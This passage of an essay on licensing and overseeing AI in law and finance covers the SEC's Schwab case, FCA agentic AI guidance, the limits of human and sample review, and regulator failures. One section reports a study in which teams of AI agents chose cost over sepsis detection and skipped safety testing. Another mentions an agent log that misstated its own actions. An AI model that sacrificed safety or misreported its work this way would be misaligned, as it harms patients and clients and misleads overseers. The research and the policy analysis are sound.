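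ASIC wrote RG 255 for software whose rules a person could read. An employee can understand how a firm has set up an LLM, what data it receives and how often it fails in testing, but nobody can trace a particular recommendation through the model as they could through a decision tree. A firm that relied on an LLM could not comply if "understands the algorithm" means being able to explain each answer, but a good firm could if it means knowing how the whole service behaves, including where it goes wrong. The looser reading makes the regular review more important, because the reviewer can't work out from the rules what advice the next customer will get.

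### America relies on disclosure

American robo-advisers generally register as investment advisers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or with a state. Registration does not mean the SEC has endorsed the firm or its software. Advisers have a fiduciary duty to act in their clients' best interests and disclose conflicts. Each must also appoint a chief compliance officer. In 2017 SEC staff advised robo-advisers to explain the limits of their algorithms, ask enough questions to give suitable advice, and test and monitor their code. The SEC has no close equivalent of a British statement of responsibilities.

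The SEC's case against Charles Schwab shows what this approach can catch and how long it can take. Schwab, one of America's largest brokers, launched its robo-adviser in March 2015 and advertised that it charged no advisory fee. The service put about 6% to 30% of each customer's portfolio in cash. Schwab told customers it had set this share using a disciplined method designed to seek the best returns. According to the SEC, Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave customers with less money for the same risk.

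Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid. If a customer invested $10,000 and the software held 10% in cash, the bank got $1,000 to lend. At a margin of 2.5 percentage points, Schwab would have made $25 a year from a customer who thought the advice was free.

The SEC said the misleading statements lasted until November 2018. In June 2022 three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million, made up of a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in repaid profits and interest. They neither admitted nor denied the findings.

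The software worked as its owners intended. Testers looking for bugs would have found nothing wrong, and a reviewer checking each portfolio against the firm's rules would have approved it, because the conflict of interest was in the rules. The most useful evidence was internal analysis that customers never saw. To find this kind of problem, a licensing regulator has to ask how the firm makes money and who chose the settings.

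The case also suggests that company fines may not deter very large firms. The settlement came seven years after the launch, cost Schwab roughly 3% of its 2021 profit and named no individuals. Mills argues that personal accountability could stop firms from treating penalties as a cost of growth. He may be right, though the British regime would deter an executive only if she thought the FCA could prove a case against her.

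### Has anyone licensed an LLM to give financial advice?

No British firm appears to have announced an FCA licence for personal investment advice given directly by an LLM, so there is no obvious financial counterpart to Garfield. Some firms may still offer such advice, because an authorised adviser could add an LLM to its service under its existing permission, just as a law firm can change its software without a new licence.

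Companies have an incentive to exaggerate when they advertise automated advice. In March 2024 the SEC fined Global Predictions, a San Francisco adviser, $175,000 for false claims that included calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Like the FTC's case against DoNotPay, this one was about advertising, so it didn't settle how good an AI adviser has to be.

The FCA says it does "not plan to introduce extra regulations for AI" and is instead helping firms test their AI. Its AI Live Testing scheme is for firms with working prototypes that are close to launch, according to its *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026). Participants get help from the regulator's staff and from Advai, a London company that checks AI systems. The first group joined in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, according to Financial Planning Today.

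Eight more firms joined in April 2026, including Barclays, UBS and Experian. *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* (Jones, 2026) lists their projects, which include explaining credit scores, detecting money laundering and providing "targeted support" for investments. Targeted support is a new kind of service, between general information and full advice, in which a firm makes a recommendation designed for a group of similar customers. For example, a firm might suggest that people with large sums in low-interest accounts consider investing some of the money.

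Some of the systems are AI agents, and others are neurosymbolic, combining machine learning with explicit rules much as Garfield does. The Paypers (2026) reported that testing should finish by the end of 2026. The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027 (*FS25/5*, 2025). Until then, outsiders can't judge whether the scheme has made any of these products safer.

Targeted support is a sensible place to start, because the firm can set fixed rules in advance for which recommendation each group should get and use an LLM mainly to explain it. But this would leave out much of what makes an LLM attractive, such as noticing that the bus driver mentioned a baby due in March and asking whether his plans have changed.

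### What the Mills Review found

Mills published his review in July 2026 after receiving 140 written submissions. He concluded that the regulatory framework was still sound, but that parts of it would come under strain as people handed more decisions to AI. He described five roles that a person might play and judged how well the existing rules would work in each:

| Person's role | What the AI does | Senior Managers Regime | Consumer Duty |
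|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Works well | Works well |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts alongside the person | Works well | Works well |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the person decides | Works well, but may need people to challenge the AI | Works well, with some questions about fair value |
| Approver | Prepares actions for the person to authorise | More complex | More complex |
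| Observer | Acts within limits while the person monitors | Under pressure | Under pressure |

Garfield's clients are approvers, because the system acts only after they agree. If Young moved from reading every document to checking a sample, his role would become more like an observer's.

Mills thinks that when the human is only an observer, senior managers' accountability "remains clear but harder to exercise". The FCA would still know which manager was named in the statement of responsibilities, but she might struggle to show that she had meaningful control over a system that made thousands of small decisions, relied on another company's model and changed over time. The Consumer Duty has a similar problem, since a customer who consented once may not understand what an agent is doing with their money six months later.

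Mills's scale is useful, but it leaves out how predictable the software is. A traditional robo-adviser that adjusts portfolios every month without asking anyone makes its customers observers on this scale. Regulators have allowed this for years because the firm can work out in advance what the software will do in almost any market. An LLM that only makes recommendations is less autonomous on the scale but may be much harder to test. Regulators should probably consider both autonomy and predictability when deciding how closely to supervise a firm.

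No firm told Mills that the accountability model should change, but many wanted the FCA to explain what "reasonable steps" means for more autonomous systems. Mills recommended that it do so. Such guidance would also help the FCA. Without a clear standard for managing AI agents, an executive accused of negligence can say that she did what everyone else was doing, and the FCA would have to prove that this was not good enough.

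Mills also recommended that the FCA work with developers to learn to assess AI models itself, so that it doesn't have to rely on what firms tell it. But he said this work should not become "a certification function". The FCA would therefore avoid approving a model that might change the next month, but customers would have no official test result to look up.

### AI agents that move money

On 24 November 2026 the FCA set out in *Our approach to Agentic AI* what it expects of companies that offer AI agents. It said responsibility for compliance stays with the regulated firm and its senior managers, whether the firm built the AI or bought it. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), firms have to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates and which controls would work in real time, including under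 stress.

According to the FCA, senior managers can be held accountable for AI agents. Mills agrees in principle but is more worried about whether those managers could show that they were in control. They differ partly because the FCA was telling firms what the law requires today, while Mills was asked to look to 2030 and beyond.

The FCA also warned technology companies that they may need a licence. Suppose the bus driver uses a general chatbot that explains savings accounts. Its maker adds a feature that compares his actual accounts, then another that moves his money to the best rate each week. The company may now be carrying on regulated activities, and calling itself a technology provider doesn't change that. Stan (2026) reports the FCA's view in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that some products will need authorisation at launch and others will need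 it later as they develop.

The FCA said it would keep assessing these services as they change. This is better than checking an agent once, provided the FCA has enough staff and data. An overnight update could let an agent arrange loans, and the FCA might first hear about it from a customer who had borrowed too much.

Ordinary banks will have to adapt even if they never offer an agent. When an agent asks a bank to send £2,000 from the bus driver's account, the bank needs to know that an agent is making the request, what the driver has allowed the agent to do and how he can get help if it makes a mistake. The FCA has asked firms to consider whether to accept such payments, and what liability they would take on.

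### What the industry and consumers want

Financial firms broadly like the present approach. UK Finance (2025), which represents banks and other financial companies, argued that regulators should not introduce extra rules or guidance for agents prematurely. TheCityUK, another industry group, asked for "targeted clarity" on how the Consumer Duty and the senior managers rules apply to particular uses of AI, especially when a firm depends on unregulated technology suppliers. These positions are compatible, but they also serve firms' interests, since firms would get more certainty without many new obligations.

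Wealth managers and advisers welcomed the Mills Review, particularly its ideas for making advice cheaper, according to Investment Week's *FCA’s AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'* (2026). Only about 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice. Wealth managers and advisers can reasonably complain that competition for the rest is unfair, because a regulated firm has to meet the full standards for advice to make personal recommendations, while a general chatbot may give very similar answers with none of those duties. Mills recommended that the FCA review this within three to six months, which would be early January 2027 at the latest.

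Members of Parliament have been more critical. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, in January 2026 the Treasury Committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that exposed consumers to serious harm. The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance senior managers need about AI.

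The FCA responded in October with examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). They cover vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and firms' ability to cope with disruption, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. He has a point, because examples of good practice don't show managers the minimum that would satisfy the FCA, though lawyers who advise nervous executives will nearly always want more detail.

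The consumer group Which? has focused on the chatbots people already use. In November 2025 it reported that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot had both missed a deliberate mistake in a question about ISAs (tax-free savings accounts). The question gave the annual allowance as £25,000, but the limit was £20,000. Which? concluded that such tools made too many errors to be relied on for financial or legal questions. The test is over a year old and today's models are much better, so it is weak evidence of how often they make such mistakes now.

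Redress is a concern whatever the error rate. About 26% of people in Mills's consumer research said they trusted general tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, but few knew that the usual routes to compensation would not apply. If a licensed robo-adviser put the bus driver's deposit into shares by mistake, he could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. If he bought the shares himself on the same advice from a general chatbot, he would probably have to rely on ordinary consumer law, against a company that had told him in its terms of service not to treat the chatbot's answers as financial advice.

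## Does a named accountable human still work when the AI acts on its own?

When Garfield launched, Philip Young read every document and had also designed the process that produced them. He could stop a mistake before it reached anyone, then change the software to prevent a repeat. If an AI acts without waiting for approval, the person named on the licence loses the chance to stop a mistake beforehand. If another company built the software, they may not be able to change it either.

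### What makes one AI more autonomous than another

Autonomy depends on who starts a task, how many steps the software takes between approvals, whether anyone can undo what it has done, and how broad a subject it covers.

Suppose the plumber connects a new legal agent to their accounts and email. The agent finds that the building company is 30 days late paying a £2,400 invoice and sends a reminder, then a letter before action. It files the claim, reads the defence and replies. It can accept any settlement above £1,800 because the plumber ticked a box allowing this when they signed up. When the building company complains that the boiler leaked, the agent also opens a dispute with the boiler's manufacturer.

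| | Garfield | The new agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work | The client uploads an invoice | The agent finds the overdue invoice |
| Steps without approval | None | A whole claim, after one general approval |
| Chance to undo a mistake | The client can correct each draft before it goes out | The document has usually gone before anyone reads it |
| Range of subjects | Debts of up to £10,000 | Any dispute that affects the business |

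No firm is known to sell exactly this, but it is a plausible next step. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, describes systems in development that research a regulation, draft a document, look for pitfalls and revise the draft. These systems stop for human guidance only if the user wants that.

The four parts don't have to increase together. LawFairy's software can assess a visa case without a lawyer, but it covers a narrow subject and the customer can get a second opinion before applying. A research agent might cover all of English law and still be fairly safe if it only writes memos for a solicitor. The plumber's new agent is riskier than either because it covers a wide subject and takes actions that are hard to undo.

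How hard a mistake is to undo depends mostly on the action. If a reminder asks for the wrong amount, an apology will usually fix it. A settlement normally binds the client once both sides have agreed, and a client who misses the time limit for a claim has usually lost it for good. Financial regulators have noticed the same problem. In a response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, Stephen T quotes the FSB's report as saying that reversing agents' actions "can be difficult or impossible".

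Most businesses still supervise their agents closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 systems in use across 26 fields. The study found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to judge the results.

How many law firms use agentic AI depends on how the term is defined. The Law Society's *The future of agentic AI in legal practice* reserves it for systems that set goals, make plans and carry them out without human instruction. Bajina's *Is the legal profession ready for agentic AI?* reports that in April 2026 the Law Society found no evidence of anyone using such systems in legal practice. Firms such as Keith and Lina say they use AI agents, but people at those firms still take or check the important steps.

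### How much can a solicitor read?

The workload and cost figures here are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any firm that grows quickly. Suppose a licensed law firm owns the new agent, which produces 10,000 documents a month. If a solicitor needs six minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 1,000 hours. If each solicitor can manage 120 hours of careful reading a month, the firm needs eight or nine of them. At £60 an hour, the check adds £6 to the cost of each document, which leaves only £1.50 of the £7.50 that Garfield charges for a letter before action.

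The firm could have its solicitors read faster, or it could hire the extra solicitors. If it hired them, it would need another eight for every further 10,000 documents and would lose much of the cost advantage that made the service possible.

Human reviewers can miss serious errors when they read quickly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies Los Angeles County's main trial court, where staff lawyers check requests for default judgment in debt cases. They have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen legal requirements across some 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4%, the creditor should not have won, for example because the debt was too old. In another 10%, the court should have awarded less money, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have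 corrected before judgment.

These were ordinary human failures, in cases brought by companies that buy old debts, so the rates may not apply to plumbers' invoices. But they show that a qualified person's approval of a document can mean very little if that person has only four minutes to review it. The law students who did the audit took about 14 minutes per case. At that speed, reviewing 10,000 documents would take more than 2,300 hours.

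A better AI should need less checking, but a firm can't determine how much less from its accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For a firm handling 10,000 documents a month, at six minutes per review, that difference would be 96 hours of work a month.

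### What a clean sample proves

The solicitor could check a sample, which the Court of Appeal has accepted as a way to supervise routine work. Suppose they pick 300 of the month's 10,000 documents at random, spend 30 hours checking them and find no errors.

If 1% of all the documents were faulty, each document would have a 99% chance of being fine. The chance that all 300 were fine would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. A higher error rate would make a clean sample even less likely. The solicitor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. (A handy shortcut is to divide three by the size of the sample.)

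An error rate just under 1% would still allow nearly 100 faulty documents a month. That might be acceptable if the faults were misspelt street names, but not if they were claims against the wrong company. To bring the upper limit on the error rate down to 0.1%, the solicitor would need to check 3,000 documents without finding an error, which would take 300 hours. If the sample of 300 contained a single error, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

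Even these modest conclusions depend partly on treating errors as independent, as firms normally do when they use a sample to predict how their AI will perform. Independence means that a mistake in one document doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. That is a reasonable assumption about a paralegal who occasionally mistypes a figure, but flawed software will make the same mistake whenever the same circumstances arise.

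Suppose the agent gets the time limit wrong whenever a contract is a deed, and 80 of the 10,000 documents involve deeds. A random sample of 300 would have about a 9% chance of including none of them. The solicitor's 1% upper limit on the error rate would still be correct, because 80 is fewer than 100, but every client with a deed would have received bad advice. A sensible firm would sample each kind of document separately, but it would have to know in advance that deeds were worth separating.

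Updates cause a different problem, because an error-free sample from May is little evidence about a new model that arrives in June. Even May's 300 documents are closer to one long test of a single version of the software than to 300 separate tests. The firm learns how that version handled that month's cases, and has to start again when the software or the cases change.

A flaw could also spread beyond one firm if many firms used the same model. Raj Panasar, LawFairy's founder, has warned that law firms' use of generative AI is a "systemic risk" to the sector, according to Legal Futures' *Generative AI a “systemic risk” to legal sector* (2026). Panasar sells a rival technology based on fixed rules, which can repeat a mistake just as consistently.

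Williams (2026), who works for a New York appeal court, goes further in *From Process to Evidence*. He argues that statistical methods don't apply to AI-written documents at all, because each is a particular piece of writing and you learn nothing about one document by judging another. That seems too strong, since a firm that has already produced 10,000 letters can define what counts as a serious fault and estimate how many of those letters contain one. Williams is right that the estimate can't certify any individual letter.

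He makes a better point about omissions. He says a reviewer can find them only by redoing the work. This may be slightly exaggerated, because an experienced solicitor might notice that a claim about a boiler leaves out whether the boiler worked. But redoing the work takes far more than six minutes.

### Do people notice an AI's mistakes?

The sampling calculation also assumes that the solicitor spots every error in the documents they read. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well people spot errors when an AI agent's work looks fine. Thirty-six people who knew the programming language Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, it passed those checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers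 had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults with a result, or 39%. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners fixed 17%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who didn't.

If the solicitor in the earlier example also caught 39% of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 documents would support an upper limit of about 2.5% on the share of faulty documents, rather than 1%. Up to 250 documents in 10,000 could then be faulty. Even if the solicitor read all 10,000, about 60 of every 100 errors would remain. These figures are only an illustration, since a solicitor who knows debt claims well should do better than a young programmer doing an unfamiliar exercise, but few firms know what share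 of errors their own reviewers catch.

Some details are useful for designing a check. People fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them their results. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but feedback probably helped. Participants also caught half the hidden faults that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one in 11 if a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but vigilance seems to fade quickly, which is a problem for anyone who reviews software that is nearly always right.

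*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies, mostly at Microsoft Research, of an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket and believed this, but the basket contained two. A legal agent could similarly record that it had served a claim when it hadn't.

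The researchers then designed a clearer display showing what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people who used the old display. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The researchers still warned that the usual approach of listing and summarising an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability".

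Expertise reduces the effect of wrong AI suggestions but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion they thought came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. So a wrong suggestion can keep a specialist from a right answer they could have reached alone. The experiment doesn't show how often real patients would be harmed, because the suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 scans, far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

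The Los Angeles project produced the most encouraging result. Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant that checks each legal requirement and highlights the passage in the court papers that supports its conclusion. In a trial with 66 law students, those using the assistant were 6% more accurate on the average requirement, and 26% faster, than those working alone. The students had more time than the court's staff do, and they were checking documents that creditors had filed rather than supervising an agent. Still, the trial suggests that giving reviewers a good tool may help a firm more than telling them to concentrate harder.

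None of these experiments took place in a working law firm. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most research on overseeing AI for being either theoretical or based on artificial tasks. A solicitor whose career depends on getting the answer right may well take more care than a volunteer.

### The moral crumple zone

That solicitor may also take the blame for things they could not control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

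Young is a poor candidate for this role because he can change Garfield's software or switch it off. But a technology company could set up a law firm and hire a solicitor as its compliance officer. Another company might supply the language model, the chief executive might set the budget for checking, and the solicitor might have time to read only 1,000 of 10,000 documents. If 200 claims then reached court with the wrong dates, the judge would want to know which solicitor was responsible, and the firm would name its compliance officer.

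*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that a manager who "neither understands nor can change the system" does not provide real human control, even if the company has named that manager as responsible. The imaginary compliance officer cannot change the system and may not understand it either. Legal Futures' *AI can do the work but it cannot inherit the lawyer’s duty* (2026) raises a similar worry about lawyers who remain personally responsible for judgements they may not have reasoned through themselves.

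The standard reply is that liability makes firms invest in safety. A firm that must pay £5,000 in compensation for a bad claim has a reason to spend money preventing bad claims, and it knows better than any regulator where the money would do most good. Personal liability can strengthen this incentive. A compliance officer who might lose their career has a reason to demand more reviewers, or to resign if the chief executive refuses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that people's tendency to over-rely on automated systems seems to vary with accountability, among other things. The person checking may therefore read more carefully if they have to answer for the result.

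Experience with invented citations is less reassuring. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports more than 1,000 court filings that contained fabricated citations. The number grew each year, despite some predictions that sanctions would deter careless lawyers. This doesn't prove that sanctions failed, because the rate of fabrication per user may have fallen as more lawyers used AI. Williams cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in a year. But many filers kept taking a risk they could have removed by looking up a case.

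Developers and law firms can't easily claim that such errors surprised them. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that false statements by legal AI are a foreseeable engineering risk rather than a random glitch. If courts accept this, it should be easier to hold a firm liable for inadequate testing, and harder to put all the blame on the solicitor who gave the final sign-off.

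Liability also works only when somebody notices the error. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to 6% of debt claims, according to Worledge and colleagues. If a firm's agent sues someone for £300 too much and that person never replies, the firm saves the cost of checking and may look more successful. Fines and compensation give firms a good reason to prevent mistakes that opponents or clients will discover, but much less reason to prevent others.

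The crumple-zone argument is therefore a strong objection to naming someone who has no power, but not a good reason to stop naming people. A regulator would do better to make sure that the named person can pause the software, decide how much checking is done and refuse an update. Britain's senior managers regime goes some way towards this, because regulators consider whether a manager took reasonable steps. A compliance officer who asked for eight reviewers and got one should have a decent defence, and the SRA should also speak to whoever refused the request.

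### Should a person check at all?

The experiments give some support to Young's prediction, in his interview with Thomas, that a human in the loop might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Human checks also cause delays. According to the SRA's *Agentic AI in legal services*, many of Garfield's clients use it late at night or in the early hours, when a solicitor is unlikely to be available to approve a letter.

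But a reviewer who misses 60% of errors still catches 40%. The reviewer would be a risk only if they damaged good drafts or made the firm so complacent that it tested its software less. Either could happen, and Garfield is well placed to find out. It could send half of its low-risk letters without a lawyer's check, then ask an independent solicitor to grade both halves without knowing which was which. Until somebody publishes a result like that, Young's view is a reasonable prediction, though Young would save money if it were true.

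The Bar Standards Board (BSB), which regulates barristers in England and Wales, is much more cautious. In guidance published in May 2026, it told barristers to approach agentic AI with "absolute caution". *Treat Agentic AI With 'Absolute Caution,' BSB Guidance Warns* (Taddia, 2026) described this as the first detailed AI guidance from a major legal regulator in England and Wales. The BSB asks barristers to consider the risk of the application, the use and the technology itself. It puts court submissions, drafting and agentic AI at the high-risk end, and spelling checks on non-sensitive documents at the low end, according to *Hands off ChatGPT* (Legal Cheek, 2026).

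That phrase is a caution, not a ban, and it isn't very precise. A barrister could reasonably wonder whether it allows an agent to collect documents for a hearing, or to file them. According to the Bar Standards Board's (2026) announcement, the guidance explains how existing duties apply to AI rather than creating new ones. The caution makes more sense for barristers than it would for Garfield, because barristers often handle disputed cases in which both the facts and the law are unusual, so an agent's previous successes are weak evidence of how it will do in the next case.

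In October 2026, the Law Society predicted that agentic AI could become the "default doorway" to the justice system, identifying people's legal problems before they recognise them and pursuing cases on their behalf. *Agentic AI could become “default doorway” into justice system* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that the Society's researchers reviewed developments in four countries and interviewed 30 people, 19 of them at the forefront of legal AI. People who build a technology tend to expect a lot from it, so the prediction is better evidence of what the industry is planning than of what will happen.

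The Law Society also warned that when a decision comes from a chain of human and machine actions, working out "where human accountability begins and ends" may be harder than deciding whether an AI made a mistake. In the plumber's case, the client set the £1,800 limit, the agent chose to settle, a supplier's model read the emails and a solicitor had approved the arrangement months earlier. The solicitor's firm would probably have to compensate the plumber for a foolish settlement, but it would be much harder to say which person had acted badly.

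These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Young is talking about small debt claims governed by fixed rules, the BSB about barristers using whatever tools they choose, and the Law Society about the next decade. The SRA still expects solicitors to answer for the AI's work and to make sure somebody reviews it appropriately, but that doesn't settle whether reading 300 documents out of 10,000 is enough. The FSB is more candid about the difficulty. Its report says monitoring agents' decisions in real time becomes impractical as their use grows, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*.

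### When agents work in teams

If people can't read everything, a firm might have several agents check each other's work. One could read the invoice, another draft the claim and a third look for mistakes. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that a team like this can behave less safely than a single agent running on the same model.

In their main experiment, the researchers asked agents to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a project manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The researchers repeated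 each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Anthropic models.

Teams chose money more often than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most five for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A firm therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team that behaves well on one task will behave well on another.

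The researchers think much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem for somebody else. Each coding agent in a team concentrated on its own part. Teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished software on real data, to notice the missed patients, or to fix the problem when they did notice. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, 84% of the single agent's advantage disappeared. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

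The same failure could happen with the leaking boiler. The agent that reads the plumber's emails would record the complaint, but the drafting agent would receive only the invoice and the amount owed, and the filing agent would check that the form is complete. The claim would not mention the leak, even though each agent had done its own job properly.

Several obvious remedies did not reliably work, including having the agents review each other's code and telling every agent that it was responsible for safety. Requiring the coding agents to report concerns to the project manager did not close the gap on the sepsis task either. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write down what a safe system had to do and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any part of it.

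The experiment surprisingly supports the idea of a named accountable person, because giving one agent both the responsibility and the power to act worked better than spreading the responsibility around. But that agent, the safety lead, could inspect and rewrite everything at the speed of the other agents, which no human compliance officer can do. A law firm that used a team of agents might need an AI safety lead inside the team and a solicitor to supervise that lead.

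The study has limits as a guide to legal work. It covered only Anthropic's models and used another Claude model to judge the agents' behaviour. Real clients also rarely set goals that cannot all be met. But a firm that promises careful legal work for £7.50 faces a milder version of the same conflict.

### Can the regulator keep watch?

If a firm's own checks fail, the SRA is supposed to notice. The collapse of PM Law, a group of 12 law firms based in Sheffield, casts doubt on whether it can. The group shut down suddenly in February 2026, and the SRA suspects a fraud of about £40 million. Its Compensation Fund expects to pay former clients £30 million.

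*SRA review lays bare missed opportunities to act earlier on PM Law* (Rose, 2026) summarises the review that the SRA commissioned from Jenner & Block. In the three years before PM Law collapsed, the SRA carried out two forensic investigations into firms in the group and an anti-money-laundering inspection, and received numerous reports about the firms. It classed the group as high risk in August 2024.

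The SRA therefore had plenty of information, but it was spread across different teams and computer systems, and the reviewers' central finding was "a failure to aggregate" it. The officer who visited in 2025 didn't know about the 2023 investigation, and nobody at executive or board level heard about the risks until the group collapsed. An earlier review, of the failed SSB Group, had reached a similar conclusion.

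PM Law was a conventional business and the suspected problem was fraud, so the case doesn't show that the SRA would miss a fault in an AI system. In some ways an AI firm should be easier to supervise, because its software can record every document and correction, and a regulator could ask for the figures instead of inspecting files in person. The SRA already meets Garfield every quarter. It could probably do the same for ten such firms, but 200 firms would mean 800 meetings a year, each with staff who understood the software.

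The warning signs would also come from separate sources. A judge might complain about one claim, the Legal Ombudsman might uphold a complaint about another, and an insurer might notice that a firm's claims were rising. Eleonora Dimitrova, a law graduate, lists similar sources in Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), and adds whistleblowing by staff. She points out that the SRA looks for patterns and signs of unmanaged risk rather than auditing everything firms do. A highly automated firm has few staff to blow the whistle, so the SRA would depend even more on connecting reports from outside the firm.

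Dimitrova expects the SRA to care less about whether somebody checked a particular document than about why the firm chose the system and what risks it had identified beforehand. That approach is sensible for investigating a failure, but the SRA has to find the failure first. It had visited PM Law as part of a wider review of compliance officers, but the visiting team did not share its findings with the colleagues handling reports about the group.

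## What could regulators license or require instead?

Suppose the plumber's agent mistakenly settles for too little. The building company owes £2,400 for the boiler, and it previously paid the plumber £500 for an earlier radiator repair. The agent finds that payment in the plumber's accounts, matches it to the boiler invoice and concludes that only £1,900 is outstanding. When the company offers £1,850 to settle, the agent accepts within seconds, because the plumber had said the agent could accept anything above £1,800.

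The plumber is £550 short and may not notice for months. The building company has no reason to correct a mistake in its favour. Under the current rules, the SRA would look first at the law firm that runs the agent and a solicitor who probably never saw the case. Researchers, campaigners and lawmakers have suggested several alternatives.

### An exam for the software

A regulator could collect old debt claims, test the agent on them and set a pass mark. The exam could be much longer than a trainee solicitor's, because an agent could work through 3,000 claims overnight, and the regulator could repeat it the next month. Customers could also compare firms' results, which they can't do now.

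Exams work for people partly because people who have one ability tend to have related ones. Someone who can answer hard questions about contract law can almost certainly read an invoice. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) argues that this doesn't hold for AI, and that a model's score on the bar exam measures "only performance on the test itself". That slightly overstates the problem, since a model that fails is probably worse at law than one that passes, but a pass is much weaker evidence about a model than about a person.

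*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. It arranged 544 questions in families of four. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

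Simple arithmetic accounts for much of that drop. A model that is right 97% of the time will get four questions in a row right about 89% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. A debt claim has many more steps. If the agent had to read or decide 30 things and was right 97% of the time on each, it would finish only about 40% of claims without a mistake. To finish 97% of claims without a mistake, it would need to be right 99.9% of the time on each step.

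Real claims should go better than the 40% figure suggests, because the researchers chose questions where failure would be surprising, and an agent can catch some of its own mistakes. But an examiner who asked each question once would have seen only the 96% to 98% figure, which is the wrong basis for a licence. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. This matters for a debt service because clients often photograph their invoices.

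A good legal exam would test the firm's whole system, including its fixed rules and its link to the client's accounts. It would run each claim several times with small changes, and the regulator would keep the questions secret so that developers couldn't train on them. One set of questions could include two invoices and one payment, the combination that the plumber's agent got wrong. But, as with sampling, an examiner would have to think of that problem first, and the result would be out of date once the firm changed its model.

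Passing the exam shouldn't change who pays for a mistake, so the law firm would still have to compensate the plumber. But a regulator might find it awkward to punish a firm for using software it had approved. This may be one reason Mills didn't want the FCA's work on AI models to become a certification function.

### A licence for the AI itself

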